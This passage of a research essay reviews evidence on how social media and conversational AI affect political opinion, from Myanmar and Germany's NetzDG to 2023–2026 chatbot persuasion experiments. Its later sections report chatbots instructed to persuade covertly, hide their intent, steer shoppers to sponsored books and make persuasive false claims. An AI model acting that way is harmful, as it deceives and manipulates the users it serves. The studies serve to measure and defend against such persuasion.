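The economists Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that Twitter's effect on American presidential elections grew over time. Twitter first became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties where festival-goers lived had more users for years afterwards. The extra users had little effect on the 2008 and 2012 elections but lowered the Republican vote in 2016 and 2020, probably because Twitter's content leaned left and moderate voters disliked what they saw about Trump. As with Fox News, the clearest effects came a decade or so after the launch.

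### Myanmar

Myanmar best fits the warning that communication technologies are most dangerous when they are new. Under military rule, a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. After foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014, the price fell to about $1.50. By 2018, the country had around 20 million Facebook accounts in a population of about 54 million, and Facebook was the only part of the internet many people used.

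Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 Facebook had only two content reviewers who could read Burmese. Most users typed in a non-standard font that the company's software could not process properly, and its translation tool turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about rainbows. Local activists had warned Facebook repeatedly since 2013.

In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began killing Rohingya civilians and burning their villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and called the company's response slow and ineffective. An assessment Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR also found that people had used the platform to incite violence, and the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this.

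Neither report measured how much of the violence Facebook caused, and the army would probably have attacked without it. In 2012, when about one person in a hundred was online, mobs and security forces in Rakhine State drove some 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya, and the soldiers who attacked in 2017 were following orders. Facebook posts may have made other citizens more willing to approve of the attacks and made the few who objected afraid to speak.

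The army also ran much of the campaign. In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, with a combined following of almost 12 million. *The New York Times* later reported that hundreds of soldiers had run pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars and other celebrities. Myanmar therefore fits three explanations: a new medium, an old hatred, and one powerful group that had learned to dominate what people saw. We can't determine from this case which mattered most.

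Protection can arrive slowly, as it did in Myanmar. Facebook had about a hundred Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018, more than a year after the massacres, and it banned the army altogether only in February 2021, after a coup. By then the new junta had blocked Facebook, and its supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging app with fewer rules.

### What changed after 2016

Alarm about fake news surged after Trump's first victory, but alarm is a poor guide to harm. *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2019), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, instead counted likes, shares and comments involving 569 websites that researchers and fact-checkers had identified as sources of false news. These interactions rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016. By July 2018 they had fallen by more than half on Facebook, while shares on Twitter had kept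 rising.

Facebook had started paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and had changed its feed to show fewer of the stories they rated false. Twitter did much less. Americans had used both platforms for the same length of time and followed the same news, so if users had just grown warier, sites publishing false stories should have become less popular on both. The difference suggests that Facebook's rules worked.

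But a fixed list of sites will tend to show a decline, because some close and others change their names to avoid fact-checkers. This would have affected the Twitter figures too, unless publishers were specifically evading Facebook's rules. The decline also may not have lasted. In October 2020 the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, reported that interactions with misleading news outlets on Facebook had roughly tripled since late 2016. Its list included newer sites and outlets that mix true stories with false ones, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other.

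Germany went further and made moderation a legal duty. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in June 2017. From 1 January 2018, a platform with more than two million users in the country could be fined up to €50 million if it failed to remove illegal content promptly.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured the law's effect online and offline. They collected every tweet containing the German word for refugee and used software to score how offensive each one was. After the law took effect, tweets by the people who had previously posted the most offensive material became 19% less offensive, and tweets by AfD followers about 5% less. Part of this drop comes from deletions, because the researchers could see only the tweets that Twitter had not deleted. The platforms the law covered gained about 8% more users than they would have otherwise.

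After the law, attacks on refugees fell by an extra 1% in municipalities where the number of AfD followers per person was one standard deviation higher, which is a small effect. A separate comparison between Germany and a weighted average of 21 other countries gives an estimate of about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds per year, or about 3% of the total that German police recorded in 2018. Attacks were falling anyway as the refugee crisis eased, and they might have fallen fastest where they had risen most even without the law. However, places with many and few AfD followers had followed similar trends before the law.

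The law seems to have reduced violence without making people more tolerant. Jiménez Durán and colleagues followed the same people over time in a large household survey and found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, even among AfD supporters. The effect on attacks by groups was twice as large as on attacks by individuals, so the most likely explanation is that removing posts made it harder for people to organise. Adaptation through law did some good here, but the audience was no harder to persuade than before, so the attacks might return if the posts did.

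### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, then called Facebook, let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no payment from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what they published.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment yet on leaving social media. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Leaving hardly changed people's political views. The researchers ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on how far apart people were on policy or how much they trusted the election. Turnout did not change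 either.

There were some smaller effects. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, but they may also have been less likely to believe false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent. They posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They also seem to have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump. That result just missed the standard of evidence the researchers had set, but an effect of that size could decide a close election.

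Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed what people saw instead of paying them to leave. Their study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, included 23,377 users. For three months, the researchers cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36% for a randomly chosen part of the sample. These users saw less abusive language and fewer posts from sources of misinformation. Their opinions did not measurably change on any of the eight measures, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

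Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists two further experiments from the same project, one on the algorithm that orders the feed and one on reshared posts. *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that these changes did not reduce polarisation either.

Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, reached a similar conclusion without an experiment. They tracked what Americans did on their phones and computers during the 2020 election and the Covid-19 pandemic, and regularly asked them to judge whether widely shared claims were true. People were no worse at judging the claims after weeks or months when they used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more.

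### Why leaving is not the reverse of arriving

These results don't prove that people had adapted to social media by 2020. When Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections, the participants' views on policy became less polarised by 0.10 standard deviations. Two years later, the same treatment had almost no effect. The change could reflect adaptation, but Gentzkow's explanation is that voters in a presidential election hear about politics everywhere, so a single source matters less. The surveys also asked about different issues. Because the two elections differed in so many other ways, comparing them can't show that the effect fades as the technology gets older.

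A more basic difficulty is that these experiments took individuals off Facebook in a country that had used it for well over a decade. Suppose Facebook had made Americans more hostile to their political opponents by rewarding angry politicians, changing which stories newspapers covered, and turning local groups into party clubs. Someone who left for six weeks would still vote for those politicians, read those newspapers and meet those neighbours. The experiment would show no effect, even if Facebook's arrival had changed the whole country. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, and Gentzkow, quoted by SIEPR, does not rule out that the platforms add to polarisation "in other ways over time."

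Social media may not have changed the United States much. By one estimate, hostility between supporters of the two main parties has grown by about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978, more than 25 years before Facebook existed. Leaving Facebook in 2020 reduced this hostility by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, or about a year and a half's growth, and the true effect could be close to zero.

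An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides direct evidence that joining and leaving have different effects. For seven weeks in 2023, Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to either a feed that showed the newest posts first or one chosen by X's algorithm. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on subjects such as the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after it was off.

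This could explain why the Meta experiments found so little. All of them took something away from people who had used the platforms for years, and the platforms' effects on their habits may have persisted. It also gives some support to the early-window hypothesis, because a user's first weeks with an algorithm seem to matter more than later ones. But this algorithm ran on a seventeen-year-old platform, and users' long experience with Twitter did not protect them from a change in what it showed them.

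Social media also still affects how people feel about political opponents. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hatred of the other party made them feel about two points warmer towards its supporters on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them feel about two points colder. These changes were small, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

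The 2020 experiments also overlapped with emergency measures that Meta had introduced around the election to limit false and inflammatory posts. As Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024, this meant that the ordinary feed used for comparison had fewer such posts than usual. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how Facebook affects people when such protections are weaker.

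### The protections are withdrawn

The weakening began at Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. Within days he dismissed about half its staff, including many who worked on safety. He also offered to restore most of the accounts it had suspended. In 2025 Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported that the weekly rate of hate speech on the platform was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than before it, until at least mid-2023, and that such posts received twice as many likes. The rise began shortly before Musk took over, so the researchers could not attribute it to any particular decision.

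YouTube stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election in June 2023. On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, allow more kinds of insulting speech about immigrants and gay and transgender people, and use its automatic filters mainly for serious offences such as terrorism and child abuse. He called Donald Trump's re-election a "cultural tipping point." Meta also gave a practical reason: it estimated that one or two of every ten posts it removed had broken no rule.

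Meta's own figures for the first quarter of 2025 show modest changes. The company said mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. Bullying and harassment made up 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07%, and violent images rose to about 0.09%. Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, the fewest since 2018. But these figures cover only content that breaks Meta's rules, which now permit more. A post that counted as hateful in December 2024 may be missing from the 2025 figures, so they don't measure how much hatred users saw.

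Meta replaced fact-checkers with a system that X already used, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a note on X cut further reposting by almost half. But most notes appeared after the post had spread, so the reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12%. By September 2025, Meta's American volunteers had written about 15,000 notes, of which the company had published 6%.

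Outsiders have also found it harder to measure what followed. Twitter ended free access to its data in early 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to track popular posts. The study of NetzDG depended on the free Twitter data. Li and colleagues published their reassuring results in September 2026, but their last interviews took place in June 2021, before either source was cut off.

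This shows that a medium can lose its protections while most of the population still uses it, though it doesn't prove that persuasive harm has risen since 2022. Meta's American fact-checking lasted about eight years, the broadcasters' rule that kept Coughlin off the air lasted about six, and the fairness doctrine lasted 38. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could quickly undo what the company had spent years building, and users had no say in it.

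### Laws that may last longer

European rules have proved harder to withdraw. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public safety, explain why they remove posts, and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2024 Germany replaced most of NetzDG, a narrower law with a measured effect on violence, with the EU act, whose effect nobody had yet measured. When Meta dropped its fact-checkers in the United States, it kept them in Europe for the time being.

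On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined X €120 million for selling the blue ticks that had once shown an account was genuine, keeping poor records of its advertisements and obstructing researchers. None of the charges concerned false or hateful posts. Later that month the American government barred five people from entering the United States, accusing them of censoring Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. A law stays in force when a chief executive changes their mind, but a government can still decide how strictly to enforce it, and may enforce it less strictly if another government threatens to retaliate.

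Age limits have become stricter as moderation has weakened. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Its regulator said in January 2026 that the companies had closed about 4.7 million accounts. Denmark's government agreed in November 2025 to seek a limit of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for one in January 2026.

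Politicians have justified these limits mainly by citing children's mental health, bullying and sexual exploitation. The Italian research on Mediaset suggests another possible benefit, since growing up with its light entertainment changed how some children voted as adults. If short-video feeds have similar effects, keeping children off them could change elections in the 2030s. Australians who grow up under the ban will not vote in a federal election until they are 18.

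## Experiments on AI persuasion and on whether people learn to resist it, 2023–2026

The adoption window for conversational AI opened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has not yet closed for the world as a whole. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive chatbot or a harmless one, instead of relying on accidents of terrain or licensing delays. As a result, they know much more about the effect of conversational AI than anyone knew about radio's or television's at the same age.

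Most of these experiments ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, just before and after a conversation. A ten-point shift means that the average answer moved by a tenth of the scale, not that 10% of people changed sides. The experiments measure how persuasive chatbots can be, but not how much harm they have done.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

The first comparisons found AI about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies that set language models, the software behind chatbots, against human persuaders. The average difference was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. But seven of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old models.

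AI is much more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults. Some discussed politics with one of 19 models, while others read a 200-word message from a model. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading its message, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

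The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Personal information about the user added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A later set of experiments compared AI with people, including expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. They also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, ordinary people, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All of them exchanged typed messages with strangers who did not know whether their partner was human.

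| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI also raised more money than the canvassers in the last experiment, where each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers increased it by 7p, even though their firm had collected for that charity for seven years.

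The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied (correlation 0.05). As of 2026, audiences had not begun to adapt by noticing falsehoods.

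Among people who had opposed the policy under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That figure doesn't subtract those who would have changed their answer anyway, so it isn't a persuasion rate. Participants also only had to agree with a statement minutes later, so the result can't be compared with Father Coughlin's 28%, which came from votes.

### What is left after months

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same issues a month later and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 team surveyed 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations.

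By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also vanished after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so selective dropout does not obviously explain the result.

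The AI's effect outlasted that of Rick Perry's television advertisements, which was gone in about a week. It is still a steep decline, so the total effect depends on how often people have such conversations. Suppose somebody has one a month, each adds *E* points, and a share *r* of any effect survives until the next month. If the effects simply add up, the total just after each conversation levels off at

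$$\frac{E}{1-r}$$

If each month's argument moved opinion by 10 points and 40% of the total effect survived each month, the total would level off at about 17 points. The true figure could be higher, since in the 2026 follow-up the effect seemed to fade more slowly after the first month, or lower, since people may tire of hearing the same case. Nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated open arguments add up.

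The fading of a persuasive effect also doesn't necessarily mean that people have learned to resist it, since someone who has drifted back to an old opinion may be just as easy to persuade a second time.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

People in these experiments talk about politics because they are paid to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The three political scientists built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

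After four weeks, the researchers randomly chose a group of users and told their assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and without arousing suspicion. Everyone else kept an ordinary assistant, and eight weeks later some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

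The covert campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, the covert campaign had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

Most users in the covert group received very little persuasion. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of them never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Without that change, more than 40% would never have encountered the subject.

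The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users who gave it few openings, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over the eight weeks, though the effect was so small that a decline would also have been hard to detect.

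Some users did notice. The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it after the study, but trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. A company that tried this might lose customers before it persuaded many people.

The 21-point shift is also relevant to the early-window hypothesis, because three months of regular chatbot use had not made the people who had the open conversation hard to persuade. Similar conversations had a larger effect in a separate online sample, 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations depending on the model, compared with 0.36 here. Those three months of practice might explain the difference, which would support the hypothesis, but the two samples came from different places, and the online participants may have used chatbots just as much.

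### Two theories of learning

Two theories from research on older media explain how an audience might become harder to persuade, and they make different predictions about chatbots.

In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people learn throughout their lives what advertisers, salespeople and campaigners want and which tactics they use. Once people recognise a remark as a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, they see a car dealer's compliment as part of the sales pitch. They may then discount the remark, or go along with it because the offer suits them.

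This is the most detailed mechanism proposed for the early-window hypothesis. But people can learn only from persuasion attempts they recognise. Users learn to trust a chatbot that gives a thousand useful answers and then slants one.

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. People who meet a weakened argument against one of their beliefs prepare defences that help them resist stronger arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which the protection also covered arguments the treatment had not mentioned.

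If McGuire was right, the strength of people's first encounters with persuasion matters. The clumsy chatbots of 2023 might have prepared their users to resist the better ones of 2026. People who first talk to a chatbot in 2026 haven't had that preparation, so late adopters could be the most vulnerable, however old the medium is. Being successfully persuaded shouldn't build resistance, so spending time with a persuasive chatbot won't necessarily help.

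### Ten questions with one persuader

The best evidence that people learn to resist a chatbot comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants earned money for correct answers to ten questions with two options each, while a partner tried to talk them into one of the answers. The partner was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for succeeding. Whether the partner argued for the right or wrong answer was random for each question.

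Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and human partners' advice 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question, to about four points by the tenth. The human partners' persuasiveness stayed steady throughout. In a second experiment, the persuasiveness of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 declined at nearly the same rate as Claude's.

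The decline came from the deceptive questions, where Claude argued for a wrong answer. Compliance on these fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. It did not clearly fall when Claude argued for the right answer. People seem to have learned when to distrust the chatbot rather than to ignore it altogether.

Quiz takers' behavior after catching Claude in a bad argument suggests the same thing. Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such a case, compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who know enough to catch one bad argument will probably catch the next, so some of this gap could appear without any learning. But the same experience with a human partner made almost no difference to compliance, which makes that explanation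 less likely.

Style may have contributed too. Both models repeated the same phrases and rhetorical patterns much more than the human persuaders did. A reader who has seen a device five times may start to recognise it as a persuasion tactic, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts.

However, the quiz made learning to resist the chatbot unusually easy. Its questions had right answers, some of which the participants already knew, and the chatbot argued for a wrong one about half the time. Few political questions would let people catch a misleading chatbot this way. People would also take far longer to notice a chatbot's errors if it were wrong only once in fifty answers. The researchers planned the main comparison in advance but looked for the decline only afterwards.

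*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports a similar pattern within single conversations, where people changed their position less often as the exchange went on. The chatbots also changed theirs less often, so both sides may just have run out of things to say.

### Labels and warnings

If resistance depends on recognising persuasion, telling people about the persuasion should build resistance faster than waiting for them to notice it. Several experiments have tested this, and their results look contradictory at first.

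*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read policy messages written by an AI. Some were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the messages were equally persuasive in all three groups.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same for live conversations with 1,500 British adults. This is probably because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot even without the label. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. This halved the persuasive effect. Those participants argued back more and were more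 aware afterwards that somebody had tried to persuade them.

A much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have motives other than accuracy and may present one side of an issue. People who read this just before a political conversation with a chatbot shifted their views 48% less than those who hadn't (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling them which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. The warning did not noticeably reduce their trust in AI generally.

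Shoppers were much harder to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot promoted those books, 61.2% did. Briefing people about the promotion and adding a "Sponsored" label cut this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

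| What people learned beforehand | Experiment | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The AI's purpose and instructions as well | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Chatbots can have motives to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 points | About half as much |
| The chatbot would promote some books, marked "Sponsored" | Salvi and colleagues | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% chose one |

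Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the political warnings did so much better. If shoppers had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The chatbot raised that share by about 41 percentage points, and the label removed roughly 6 of those points, or 14% of the chatbot's effect. Allowing for sampling error, the label could have removed about 30% of the effect at most, which is still less than the smallest reduction in Orchinik and Rand's interval.

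More likely, the shoppers had little reason to resist. Participants in the political experiments mostly had an opinion to defend, while somebody looking for a free novel may not mind that a publisher paid for the suggestion. Friestad and Wright's model allows for this, because in it people use what they know about persuasion to get what they want. The wording may matter too, since shoppers who see "Sponsored" learn that somebody paid, but not that the chatbot will describe the book selectively.

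Only 22% of shoppers who used the promoting chatbot without a label reported any bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 15% reported bias. Hiding the intent therefore also removed an experience from which users might have learned.

All these warnings came immediately before the conversation or stayed on the screen during it. No experiment tested whether people remember a warning a week later, or still read it after seeing it a hundred times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their warning may become less effective as users get used to it. If so, a warning that worked at first would protect people less as they gained experience with the medium.

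### Experienced users

Comparing heavy and light users of AI tests the hypothesis more directly and gives it little support. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) exposed 274 Americans to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to extract money for no reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. People with more experience of AI were about as likely to give in as people with less. The odds of giving in were multiplied by 0.98 for each step up the experience scale (95% interval 0.77 to 1.25).

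Teaching people about manipulation did help them resist it. Before meeting the chatbot, half the participants played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. They saw examples of manipulation and wrote persuasive messages themselves, which is close to what inoculation theory recommends. The players' odds of giving in to the chatbot were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video on the history of AI, but the sample was small, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

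People who are confident with AI may even be easier for it to persuade. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in an invented situation that was new to all 407 participants. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, although they did not trust it more. The covert campaign on basic income likewise seems to have affected the platform's heaviest users more, though most differences between groups in that study could be due to chance. These results fit Sam Altman's worry about careless users better than the idea that people learn to resist AI persuasion.

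Such comparisons can mislead, because heavy users may have liked and believed chatbots from the start. Two studies avoid this problem by following the same people for a month.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake, with and without a chatbot's help. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21%. But when they judged new items alone straight after a session, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. In tests taken before the week's session, their accuracy did not change significantly.

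The participants seem to have come to rely on the chatbot. That was sensible because it was arguing for the truth, but the study can't show how they would have responded to one that argued for false claims. Each test also had only four new items, so the 15.3% figure is less certain than it sounds.

The other study comes closer to testing the hypothesis. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout, and reported after every session how much the conversation had changed their opinion. If people learn to resist, the change they report should shrink from week to week. The paper describes and releases the data but does not report such a decline, so the question remains open, and others can use the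 data to test it.

The data have some faults for this purpose. The chatbots had instructions to point out errors in people's reasoning, not to win them over to a position. Fewer than a third of those who registered completed all four weeks, and people annoyed by the chatbot may have left first. But the sample includes 69 people who had never heard of language models such as ChatGPT, and few persuasion experiments after 2025 will find many such people. Researchers could therefore compare newcomers with everyone else.

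### Why a month says little about years

Four weeks or ten questions is very little compared with the years people took to get used to radio or television. Audiences might learn slowly, from a scandal, a school lesson or a friend who lost money to a scam, and a short study would miss that. They might also learn fast and then forget. The decline in the quiz is not enough to predict the next five years.

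Experiments also prevent people from resisting persuasion by avoiding it, because participants must usually stay for at least two or three exchanges before they can finish and be paid. Outside a study, someone who dislikes being lectured can close the window or change the subject. If people adapt mainly by avoiding persuasive chatbots, total harm would fall even if experiments kept finding large effects.

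AI persuaders are improving too. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would most change a person's views. They then had chatbots generate at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one the model ranked highest. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial models that were already persuasive. The method is a small working version of the fast-learning persuader that Daniel Kokotajlo imagined in 2020.

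If people are learning to resist AI persuasion, improvements in the models could hide it. Three experiments on British adults, all using chatbots that argued with facts and evidence, allow a rough comparison over time. The best commercial model of spring 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points. The models in the expert contests, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, moved it by 13 to 14 points, and a newer model moved it by 12.6 in July 2026. The effect had not fallen, even though the public had gained more than a year's experience with chatbots. But the models and issues changed between experiments, and the last study used issues on which people had proved easy to persuade, so its figure may be too high.

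Researchers would have to keep the AI model fixed over time to separate the two trends. They could use a model whose weights anyone can download, give it the same instructions and issues every year, and test newcomers and long-time users separately. If the model's persuasive effect fell among long-time users but not among newcomers, that would be good evidence that people learn from experience.

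## AI persuasion in use and the rules made for it, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users within a year. ChatGPT passed a billion in August 2026, about 44 months after launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. TikTok took 49 months, Instagram 92 and Facebook 103, and those companies counted monthly users, which makes a billion easier to reach. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported that OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion sooner, by the end of 2025.

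By late September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of adults had tried it by early 2025, a little over two years after its release. Radio took about nine years to reach a third of American homes, and television took about six. Social media went from 5% of adults to a third in about four years. The comparison favors chatbots because families had to buy a radio or a television, while ChatGPT was free on phones they already owned, and because Pew counted anyone who had used it even once.

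Some rivals grew faster because companies built them into products people already used. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram and reported a billion monthly users after 20 months. Company figures can be too high, though. Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini chatbot in May 2026, when the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. By either figure, a handful of companies decide how most of the world's chatbots answer, whereas hundreds of station owners shared control of American radio in the 1930s.

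Most of this use is unrelated to politics, but the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to inform their choice in the week before the 2024 general election.

### Fakes and robocalls, 2023–2025

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing buying votes spread. His party lost, and commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik later argued that nobody had shown that the recording changed the result. The parties had been close in the polls, and Slovak politicians had been spreading false claims to a distrustful public for years.

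In January 2024 thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip that week's primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden won easily, and nobody measured whether the call kept anyone at home. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win with 63% of the vote.

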